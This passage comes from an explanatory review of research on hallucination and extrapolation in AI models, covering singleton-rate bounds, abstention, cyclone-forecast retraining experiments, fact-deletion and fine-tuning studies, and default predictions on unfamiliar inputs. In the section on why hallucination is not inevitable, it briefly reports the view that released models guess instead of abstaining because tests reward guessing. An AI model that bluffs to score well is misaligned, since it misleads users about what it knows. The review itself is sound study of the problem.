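The Good-Turing estimate requires independent draws. Training text doesn't meet this requirement, because websites copy one another and developers remove duplicate documents before training. In the toy sample, keeping only one notice per person would leave five notices, each naming its person once. The estimate would rise from 30% to 100%, although the chance that the next notice names somebody new would be unchanged. The real distortion is smaller because developers remove copied documents but not every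 repetition of a fact. Still, the singleton rate in a cleaned training set may be a poor estimate of the missing mass.

The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect even higher error rates when it doesn't hold. That is plausible for users who ask mostly about obscure people, but users who ask mostly about celebrities should get fewer errors than the bound implies.

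The evidence on calibration is limited. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that its confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good answers. Kalai and Vempala cite this result in support of their theory, but note that calibration on a multiple-choice test is different from calibration over everything a model might write. Calibration over everything may be intractable to measure because there are exponentially many ways to word a fact, so they suggest testing the theory on artificial data with one wording per fact. Miao and Kearns later did this with small models.

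### Why hallucination is not inevitable

Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable, although their paper is titled "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate". Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to anything else.

Such a system doesn't contradict the theorem, because it is not calibrated in the theorem's sense. Suppose the source text always gives a date when it mentions a birthday, and 20% of those mentions are of people missing from the training data. A model that gives the right date for everyone it has seen and says "I don't know" about everyone else makes no errors. Its responses are above the threshold 100% of the time, but the source text gives those responses only 80% of the time, because it gives a date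 where the model says "I don't know". The difference, δ, is 20 points, which cancels the singleton rate.

This differs from calibration in the ordinary sense, because the abstaining model never overstates its confidence. It departs only from the training text, in which people seldom say that they don't know something. The theorem therefore shows that a model can't both imitate such text closely and avoid errors about arbitrary facts. It still allows a model to avoid those errors while being honest about its uncertainty.

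Pretraining rewards imitation, so the bound applies most directly to models that have had no further training. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but this increases δ. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. They add that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable regardless of a model's size or search tools. They say released models still guess because most tests give no credit for abstaining, an explanation based on incentives rather than missing data.

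### A bound that does not need calibration

The model that answered "3 July" for everyone was badly calibrated and still wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a general result of this kind. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. If the training data contain only true statements, every hallucination must fall outside them. They show that nearly every statement the model generates outside the training data is a hallucination, provided that true statements are rare and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

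Suppose at most 1,000 statements of some kind are true, and a million statements are absent from the training data. If a model spreads its innovations evenly over the million, at most one in a thousand is true. If it concentrates on a single unseen statement, that statement also has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. For these numbers, the theorem implies that with 95% probability, at least 98% of the innovation rate comes from false statements.

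Without an extra assumption about how probability is distributed over unseen statements, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training set grows, so it does not rule out eliminating hallucination with enough data. Das and Srivastava show that under the same assumptions, a model that innovates at all must hallucinate at a comparable rate, however large the training set.

A bound that does not assume calibration, however, depends on the innovation rate, which is a property of the trained model and cannot be calculated from the training data alone, as the singleton rate can. Das and Srivastava divide by the number of true statements plus one to convert their result back into missing mass. With 1,000 true statements, a missing mass of 20% guarantees only that the hallucination rate is at least about 0.02%, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

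Their framework also counts a statement as true if it can occur in the source of the training text, and as a hallucination otherwise. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, hallucinations therefore include correct statements that Wikipedia happens to lack. A model that correctly adds two unfamiliar numbers is innovating too, but it can use a rule, so the statements it hasn't seen are not all equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava's conclusion that a model can avoid hallucination only by never innovating therefore applies to arbitrary facts, not to everything a model might infer.

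Das and Srivastava experimented with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. They trained one set on 10,000 invented personal records, each with a name, birth date, birthplace, degree, university, job and employer. Every generated record that wasn't in a model's training data was false, as expected with random records. They trained another set on 2,350 customer reviews, and people and language models judged whether each generated text could be a review. The share that failed closely tracked the innovation rate. But a text that doesn't read like a review is closer to gibberish than to a plausible falsehood, so this is weak evidence about modern language models. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for those models.

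### When unseen statements are true

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) drops the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, under which a language model could hardly ever discover anything. It divides unseen statements into a small frontier of plausible candidates and a vast remainder that is almost entirely false. Each candidate on the frontier has a chance of being true that lies between two limits, α and β.

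The frontier is where a model's assumptions help it infer an answer but do not determine the answer. A model that explores the frontier produces both discoveries and hallucinations, in a ratio that depends on how likely each candidate is to be true. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model produces an average of one hallucination per discovery, and if the chance is 10%, it produces an average of nine.

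The singleton rate limits both outcomes, since both draw on the missing mass. For a well-calibrated model and a large training set, Uzunoglu and colleagues show that the expected rate of discovery lies roughly between

α × (1 − ρ) × singleton rate  and  β × singleton rate,

where ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. With a singleton rate of 20%, α at 0.1, β at 0.3 and ρ at 0.5, discoveries would make up between 1% and 6% of the model's output. These values are only illustrative, because α and β are hard to estimate in practice.

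To test whether singletons help discovery, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, to propose materials. The models received a set of chemical elements, the desired properties and the crystal geometry, and had to name the exact formula. A singleton was a combination of elements that occurred in only one training example. All the test materials entered the database after the training data did. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100% across training sets of equal size, the share of test materials that gpt-oss-20b found within 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. Success also rose steadily in a second task, finding the single edit to a DNA sequence that would produce a specified activity in three cell types.

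A training set with more singletons usually covers more combinations of elements, which alone might explain the gain. So Uzunoglu and colleagues built more sets of 10,000 examples that always covered the same 5,000 combinations. With no singletons, each combination had two examples. At a singleton rate of 40%, 4,000 combinations had one example and the other 1,000 had six each. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate.

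Calibration also mattered, as the theory predicts. When gpt-oss-20b made three or five passes through its second-stage training data instead of one, its calibration error rose with the singleton rate, and having more singletons no longer helped.

These experiments do not fully match the theory. The singletons are combinations of elements, not individual facts, and the training sets were built to have chosen singleton rates, so they are not random samples. The later materials also differ much more from the training data than the theorems assume, since the theorems concern new cases from the same source. On those materials, 98% to 99% of the formulas that gpt-oss-20b proposed were absent from its training data at every singleton rate, so when discoveries increased, hallucinations decreased. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore ran a test closer to the theory, on materials they had withheld from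 the original database. There, a higher singleton rate led the model to propose more unseen formulas, and both discoveries and hallucinations increased.

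## Experiments that remove or thin out training data

The most direct way to test whether missing data cause false inferences is to train the same model twice, once with the relevant examples and once without them. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so most researchers who have done this used small or older models. The clearest experiment concerns tropical cyclones.

### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

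*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses FourCastNet, a neural network that takes in the state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Repeating this step gives a forecast for several days. FourCastNet learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

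Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues took the training data for 1979 to 2015 and removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). These were roughly the moments with a storm of Category 3, 4 or 5, and they made up a quarter of the data. A smaller training set might itself make a model worse, so they also built a comparison set of the same size by randomly deleting moments without strong storms. They trained five models on each set, from different random starting values, and tested them on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that counted as Category 5 in ERA5, with pressures below 970 hPa.

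One of these storms was Hurricane Lee of 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day. The models whose training data included strong storms forecast this strengthening about a day late, and the pressure fell below 970 hPa in nearly all their forecasts. The results differed little between models trained on the complete data and those trained on the randomly thinned data. The five models trained without strong storms each started from 51 slightly different initial states, which gave 255 forecasts. In all of them, Lee weakened at first, then strengthened slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster using these models would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

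The other storms gave similar results. When a forecast began a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the models trained without strong storms had some skill for about a day. After that, the predicted storm strengthened much more slowly, and its pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after the crossing, these models predicted that the storm would weaken, back towards the pressures in their training data. This shift towards the training data resembles the shrinkage in the railway example, although FourCastNet had no explicit prior. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation became unstable and broke down.

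The usual accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem. The models trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms. They also predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well, probably because a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. Agreement between forecasts would have been misleading too, since five separately trained models all made the same error on Lee.

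Sun and colleagues also considered whether a failure to learn physics could explain the result. In a real cyclone, the pressure force towards the centre roughly balances the forces that push rotating air outwards. Within about 200 km of the centre, neither the models trained on complete data nor those trained without strong storms reproduced this balance. Since both kinds of model had this fault, it can't explain why only one kind failed on Category 5 storms. The models trained on complete data also made the storms somewhat too weak, so missing examples explain the difference between the two kinds of model but not all of the error.

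### Learning from storms in another ocean

Sun and colleagues also made two training sets that each left out strong storms from only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. When tested on Category 5 storms from that basin, the resulting models forecast that every storm would strengthen, and for many they forecast pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as those trained on the full data. They did worse overall, possibly because their training data contained fewer strong storms.

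This partial success is somewhat surprising, because the inputs implicitly encode location, so the model could have learned separate rules for each ocean. It apparently learned something about strong tropical cyclones in general.

Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way. The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many higher-latitude winter storms with pressures below 988 hPa, so low pressure was not new to the models. Those storms, however, draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released by condensing water. Wind speed rises steeply as pressure falls in the tropics, but the link is much looser at higher latitudes, where low pressure often comes with light winds. Examples of low pressure were therefore not enough, and the models needed examples of the same physical process.

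### Newer models and record-breaking weather

Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, a model from 2022, but they expect newer AI weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in much the same way. Researchers have since tested newer models on record-breaking weather, without changing the training data.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, a leading physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It defined a record as a value beyond anything in the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. For 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, although one heatwave can account for many of them. The AI models mostly did better than HRES on average, but HRES had smaller errors on heat, cold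 and wind records at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

Part of this pattern would appear even in a perfect forecast. Models like these learn to predict something close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the possible temperatures on a certain kind of day follow a bell curve centred on 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and a forecaster correctly predicts 38°C. The days that turn out hotter than 40°C average about 41°C, so the forecast looks about 3 degrees too low on those days. On days above 42°C, it looks nearly 5 degrees too low. The apparent error grows as we select more extreme days, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

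Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion in *Beyond the record*. Zhang and colleagues had tried to address it by also scoring cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. But Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the choice of reference data also matters. For temperature records in 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when forecasts were compared with ERA5, but larger errors when they were compared with HRES's own initial state. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

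Two other papers suggest that the AI forecasts contain useful information about extremes even when they understate them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to each model's forecasts and found that GraphCast and FuXi were then the most informative in most settings, including for records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that all the models it compared contained similar amounts of information, and that their ranking depended largely on how heavily a score penalised misses and false alarms.

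Newer AI systems avoid part of the problem by producing an ensemble of possible forecasts, which gives a probability for a record. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these systems with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on the records of 2022. Two days ahead, the AI systems' error scores in the record range were 18% to 34% lower for heat and 34% to 41% lower for cold. Ten days ahead, they were only 2% to 10% lower for heat and 9% to 17% lower for cold. For wind, three of the AI systems did better than the physics-based ensemble at the record threshold and the fourth did worse.

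These scores also improve when a model gives records a low probability and none occurs. For Google's WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement in two-day heat forecasts came from such cases, and its error on the records that did occur barely changed.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, measured how often record heat exceeded every forecast in an ensemble. Of the heat records observed in 2022, 39% to 45% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on the lead time, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast, another Google model. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, so on this measure the AI models' advantage was mostly over uncorrected forecasts. The AI models still scored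 better than the corrected ensemble on measures that also count false alarms.

The good results on records are consistent with the cyclone experiment. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may resemble conditions that a globally trained model has seen elsewhere. For example, a record temperature in Scotland may be ordinary for a summer day in Spain. Sun and colleagues' single-basin experiments suggest that examples from elsewhere can help, but their models trained without any strong tropical cyclones had no comparable examples in their training data.

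Newer models still forecast a tropical cyclone's path better than its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

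The two models may understate cyclone winds because they learned the error from ERA5, not because they saw too few strong storms. ERA5 understates these winds, and the models' wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after their developers trained them further on operational weather analyses. Smoothing is another possible cause. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) attributes AI models' weakness on extreme heat 10 to 15 days ahead largely to overly smooth output, which flattens peaks, and reports that better training methods can reduce the problem. It is hard to tell these causes from a lack of examples unless researchers retrain a model, as Sun and colleagues did.

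### Deleting the documents behind a question

The closest equivalent for language models, a study by Kandpal and colleagues, is several years old. It began with correlations between accuracy and the number of relevant documents in the training text. BLOOM, an openly available model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% with around 10,000. The subject's fame was not enough to explain this, because among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy was unrelated to how often the subject appeared overall.

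To check whether questions about obscure subjects are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how accurately people answered questions with the necessary text in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. Language models showed the same pattern when given a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. This suggests that models had failed on these questions because they lacked the information, not because the questions were harder.

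Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web text. They picked 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained a second model on the rest. The deletions removed about 30% of the collection, since popular subjects appear in many documents. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small for questions that had few, because the first model already got most of them wrong.

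This is good evidence that the documents matter, but the experiment was less well controlled than the cyclone experiment. The second model was trained on less text and was slightly worse overall, and Kandpal and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a randomly thinned collection. The small drop in accuracy on rare questions doesn't replace that comparison, because accuracy on them was already too low to fall much. Their method for finding relevant documents was also rough. Of 300 documents they checked by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

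*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a more flexible method for adding or removing documents about chosen facts during pretraining. Adding documents made a model more likely to learn a fact, and removing them made it less likely. But the model still failed to learn some facts after documents were added, and it learned others even though documents had been removed. In the second case, the search for relevant documents may have missed a few, or the model may sometimes infer the right answer from the remaining data. Removing the relevant documents therefore does not always lead to a false inference.

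### Changing how many facts appear only once

Kalai and Vempala's theory predicts that a calibrated model's hallucination rate depends on the singleton rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested this by controlling how often each fact appeared in artificial training sets.

Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item in a statement based only on the item before it. The training data were statements about films, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is lower than the singleton rate, which the theory allows because the models' miscalibration also rose.

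However, Miao and Kearns's models with more singletons also had more distinct facts to learn. Uzunoglu and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on materials by keeping the number of combinations fixed.

In a second experiment, Miao and Kearns kept the singleton rate fixed and deliberately made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to a few randomly chosen examples. Counting 312 of 5,000 film statements twice cut hallucination by half in some cases. The benefit disappeared when they counted every statement twice, because that leaves the proportions unchanged. Miao and Kearns suggest that the extra weight makes a model generate the repeated facts more often, and so produce fewer of the uncertain statements that are likely to be false.

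They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. With T5-Small and a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training. Hallucination fell by about 40%, and miscalibration rose. The model's accuracy at completing sentences, such as one giving a person's birthday, stayed about where it had been before the repetition. Without repetition, this accuracy kept improving slowly, so repetition left recall somewhat lower than it would otherwise have been.

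Late repetition, which worked for T5, increased hallucination in both versions of GPT-2 tested, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to current language models than T5 is, so this smaller reduction is probably the better guide to what the method could do for them, although GPT-2 is very old and small. Repeating examples at both stages did not help any of the four models.

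*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) repeated the bigram experiment and found a smaller and more uneven reduction in hallucination. It also studied the random noise that developers add during training to protect personal data. This noise also makes a model less calibrated, but hallucination rose with the amount of noise. Miscalibration therefore reduces hallucination only if it moves probability towards true statements.

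The reductions also apply to text that a model writes without a question to answer. A model can make fewer errors there by sticking to a small set of familiar facts, but Miao and Kearns warn that it might then bring up those facts too often. The repeated examples don't help someone who asks about a person missing from the training data, because they contain no information about that person.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

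In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of teaching a model new facts after pretraining. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question with ten different sets of example questions, collecting 17 answers each time. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown to the model. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized question-and-answer sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

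The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If Gekhman and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did little harm. After 50 passes it had memorised all of them, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. The relationship was close to linear:

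accuracy (in %) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *k* − 8.3 × *u*,

where *k* is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and *u* is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. If the model has learned everything in the set, the formula gives 44.2% when all the facts are known and 28.6% when all are unknown. The harm did not come just from having fewer known facts to train on. When Gekhman and colleagues deleted the unknown facts and trained on the smaller set that remained, accuracy hardly fell even after 50 passes.

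The most striking drop was on questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts still got 96% of these right if training stopped early, but only 56% after 50 passes. The answers to these questions were not missing from the model's earlier training. Gekhman and colleagues' experiment therefore shows a different route to false answers from the one in Kandpal and colleagues' work, because learning new facts damaged the model's use of facts it already had. (They measured accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination.)

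One possible reason is that the model applies newly learned answers to questions they don't fit. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the answers a model had recently learned became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Another possible reason is that the model learns a general way of responding to unfamiliar questions. Researchers have tested this by relabelling the unfamiliar examples.

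### How many exposures a fact needs

Small language models need to see a fact far more often than the best possible model in the theory of singletons, which remembers a fact after seeing it once. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) mixed invented facts into the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters and varied how often each fact appeared. Because the facts were invented, the number of exposures was known exactly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

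The paper notes that earlier work on artificial text also found nearly perfect recall after 1,000 exposures, while Kandpal and colleagues' counts suggest much slower learning. It suggests that those counts may be too high, since a document can mention both the subject and the answer without stating the fact. When Kandpal and colleagues checked documents by hand, only a third contained enough to answer the question, which supports this explanation.

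If small models need hundreds of exposures, many of their false inferences should concern facts that appear more than once, which Kalai and Vempala's minimum doesn't count. According to the research that *Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews, each exposure slightly raises the probability a model assigns to a fact, and the gain fades unless the fact comes up again. Models also recall facts better when the training text words them in several ways, so repeating one sentence may help less than stating the fact in the same number of different sentences.

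Larger models seem to need fewer exposures to a fact. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied relations such as the one between a company and its chief executive. It measured how often a subject and its answer had to appear together before a simple linear formula could turn the model's internal representation of the subject into the answer. Two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far fewer appearances than one with 1 billion. The paper cautions that three models are too few for a firm conclusion, and a linear representation does not guarantee a correct answer. But Kandpal and colleagues found a similar advantage for larger models. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

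The figure of 1,000 exposures is therefore probably too high for current models. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the models in that experiment and about 140 times as many as the one Kandpal and colleagues retrained.

Projecting the results of old models forward is also risky. Kandpal and colleagues extended BLOOM's trend on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model, to match people who had the text in front of them. The estimate holds only if nothing but size changes, and developers have also changed their training data and methods. Many systems can now search the web too.

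Making a model larger can't help with an arbitrary fact that its training data neither contain nor imply, so for such facts the results from small models should also hold for large ones. When the missing answer follows a pattern, a larger model might work out the pattern from weaker examples, which Sun and colleagues' model failed to do with cyclones. Testing that would require retraining a current model without the strong examples. The tests of language models also gave no credit for declining to answer, so they don't show how often a model trained to decline when it lacks the answer would have done so.

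## Experiments on what models output as inputs become unfamiliar

Retraining a model without the relevant examples shows that missing data cause errors, but not why the model gives one wrong answer instead of another. To study that, researchers give a trained model inputs that are less and less like its training data and record how its output changes. An input is unfamiliar if training gave the model little or no information about it. A model's default prediction is the answer it falls back on when it can infer little from the input.

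### The best constant answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that neural networks' outputs tend to move towards a single output as inputs become less familiar. They call it the optimal constant solution, the output that would do best on the training data if the model had to give the same output for every input.

The best constant answer depends on the loss, which is the penalty that training reduces. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, it is the share of each class in the training data, so a classifier with ten equally common classes would give each a probability of 10%. For a network trained with squared error to predict a number, it is the average of the training values. With the third loss in the study, the network predicts both a number and a margin of uncertainty, and the best constant answer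 is the training average with a margin as wide as the spread of the training values.

Kang and colleagues used eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. For example, they gave sketches to classifiers trained on photographs, and blurred faces to a network that estimates age. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant the two were indistinguishable, and 1 meant they were perfectly separable. With all three losses, outputs were generally closer to the best constant answer on test sets with higher scores.

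The networks that predicted their own uncertainty gave wider margins on unfamiliar inputs. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that all of a network's outputs shrink towards zero on such inputs.

The evidence is weaker for text than for images. To make the shift in the review dataset larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that had been misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the average output closer to the constant answer. They also acknowledge that the unfamiliarity score can be misleading. A test set of one distinctive kind of training image would score high, although the network should do well on it.

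### Weak signals and learned constants

Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights and then adds learned constants, called biases. The biases are the same for every input, so only the rest of the calculation carries the signal from the input. Kang and colleagues found that this signal was weaker for unfamiliar inputs, especially in the later layers.

A small example shows how a weak signal leads to the default prediction. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs, and 80% of its training photos show cats. It calculates

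probability of cat = 1 / (1 + e^−(*c* + *s*)),

where *c* is a constant and *s* is the signal from the photo. If training has set *c* to 1.39, a signal of zero gives 80%, the best constant answer. A clear photo of a dog might have a signal of −6, which gives a 1% chance of a cat. A photo of a truck might have a signal of only −0.5, and the classifier then gives a 71% chance of a cat, mostly because cats were common in training.

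The signal weakens because a layer's weights respond mainly to the few directions in which the training data varied. Suppose a layer passes on only the first of two numbers. It turns (3, 1) into 3 but (1, 3) into 1, although the two inputs are equally large. If three layers in a row each pass on a third of the usual signal, only 1/27 of the usual signal remains.

Kang and colleagues also calculated what their networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero. The result closely matched the best constant answer. They saw the same pattern in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in small networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network.

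Their mathematical analysis of a simplified two-class network shows that training favours weights that respond to very few directions, so an unfamiliar input can easily lose most of its signal. The learned constant depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes, so it matches the best constant answer only if the class balance among those examples resembles that of the whole training set.

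Later theory supports part of this account. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) analyzes classifiers trained well past the point where they fit their data, with a common penalty on large weights. In the limit, the signal from unfamiliar classes falls to zero, and the average output gives every class the same probability. However, a classifier that confidently named a different class for each image could have the same average, so the average alone does not show that individual outputs are uncertain. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how far the output for each input was from the constant answer.

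In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) rely on a similar tendency in models that make predictions from a table of labelled examples. They briefly retrain the model's output stage to reverse its own answers on a new batch of data while staying accurate on familiar cases. This should be easier when the batch is unfamiliar, because the model is less sure of its answers. Their proof covers only extreme shifts, and the condition it requires did not hold on any of the ten datasets they checked. But when they measured the effect directly, it was in the predicted direction on nine of the ten.

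### Unfamiliar inputs that produce strong signals

Some unfamiliar inputs produce a stronger signal than familiar ones. When Kang and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to mislead a classifier, the signal grew in every layer they measured, and the outputs moved away from the best constant answer.

The age-estimating network was another exception. Its predictions moved towards the constant answer when the faces were blurred, but random specks moved them away from it, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, whether its predictions move towards the constant answer depends on whether the input contains something its weights respond to, and a person looking at the image might not be able to tell.

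Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a mild condition on the weights, a classifier built from ReLU units approaches 100% confidence as almost every input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. This seems to contradict the 2023 findings. The classifier's score for each class is made of flat pieces joined together, and an input that is scaled up far enough stays on one piece. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to the input, which pushes the confidence toward 100%.

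The cat and dog classifier shows how both results can be true. If multiplying the truck photo's pixel values by ten also multiplies its signal by ten, *s* becomes −5. The classifier then gives a 97% chance of a dog, although it favoured a cat before the change. It gives the constant answer when the signal is weak and becomes nearly certain when the signal is very strong. The theory in the 2023 paper limits the size of inputs, whereas Hein and colleagues let them grow without limit.

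Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on ordinary images and noise. The table gives the average confidence of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The last column is for a classifier also trained to give all ten classes equal probability on noise, including noise adjusted to raise the classifier's confidence.

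| Test images | Ordinary training | Also trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 76% | 76% |
| House numbers | 80% | 26% |
| Noise | 83% | 10% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100% | 11% |

With ordinary training, confidence fell on house numbers and unadjusted noise, as the 2023 findings would predict, but only to about 80%. The best constant answer would give 10%, so a network can move towards that answer without getting close to it. The extra training fixed the overconfidence on noise and reduced it on house numbers, but made no difference on photographs of other classes, which look much more like the training data.

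Classifiers can also be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs whose pixel values are within the normal range. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until the ordinary classifier was 99.9% confident, then brought the pixel values back into range. The classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (2025) also constructed inputs far from the training data that a model classified with high confidence.

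It is therefore reasonable to expect a classifier to give its default prediction when ordinary changes such as blur or a new drawing style weaken the signal, but not when inputs are unusually large or designed to raise its confidence.

### Networks that predict a number

A network that predicts a number has no built-in upper limit on its output. With few inputs and no normalisation, a ReLU network continues the last straight piece of its curve. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, for infinitely wide networks, some training sets make the average output grow without limit far from the data. A single layer norm prevents this because it rescales the numbers it receives to a fixed average and spread.

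Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms and tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation had an *R*² of 0.50 on the larger proteins, compared with 0.31 for a network without it. On proteins of familiar size, the scores were nearly equal, at about 0.60 and 0.58. The researchers warn that a limited output may still be wrong, because in some problems the trend continues beyond the training data.

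A network's output can also level off far from the best constant answer. *Exactness at Inference* fitted the curve *x*² between −3 and 3 with a network of sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs. Outside that range, the output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above 3, the average of *x*² over the training range.

Ziomek and colleagues think their result is compatible with the 2023 experiments because images have so many dimensions. In high dimensions, most pairs of training inputs point in nearly unrelated directions, so the conditions under which they proved that outputs run away are very unlikely to occur. *Exactness at Inference* adds that a classifier's probabilities can't grow without limit. But a classifier can still assign a probability of 100% to a wrong answer. The paper also points out that a plausible constant prediction can be more dangerous than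 a runaway one because it arouses less suspicion.

### Making the default a cautious one

Developers can sometimes choose a loss for which the best constant answer is to abstain. Kang and colleagues tried this with CIFAR-10. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. With ten equally common classes, naming any one class regardless of the image earns an average of

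0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

A network trained to predict the points for each option should therefore default to predicting −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it should abstain. In the experiment, it abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because the correct output in its training data was always a class. On this and three other image datasets, the two networks scored similarly on familiar images, but the one that predicted points outscored the classifier by more as the images became less familiar.

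### Language models and unfamiliar questions

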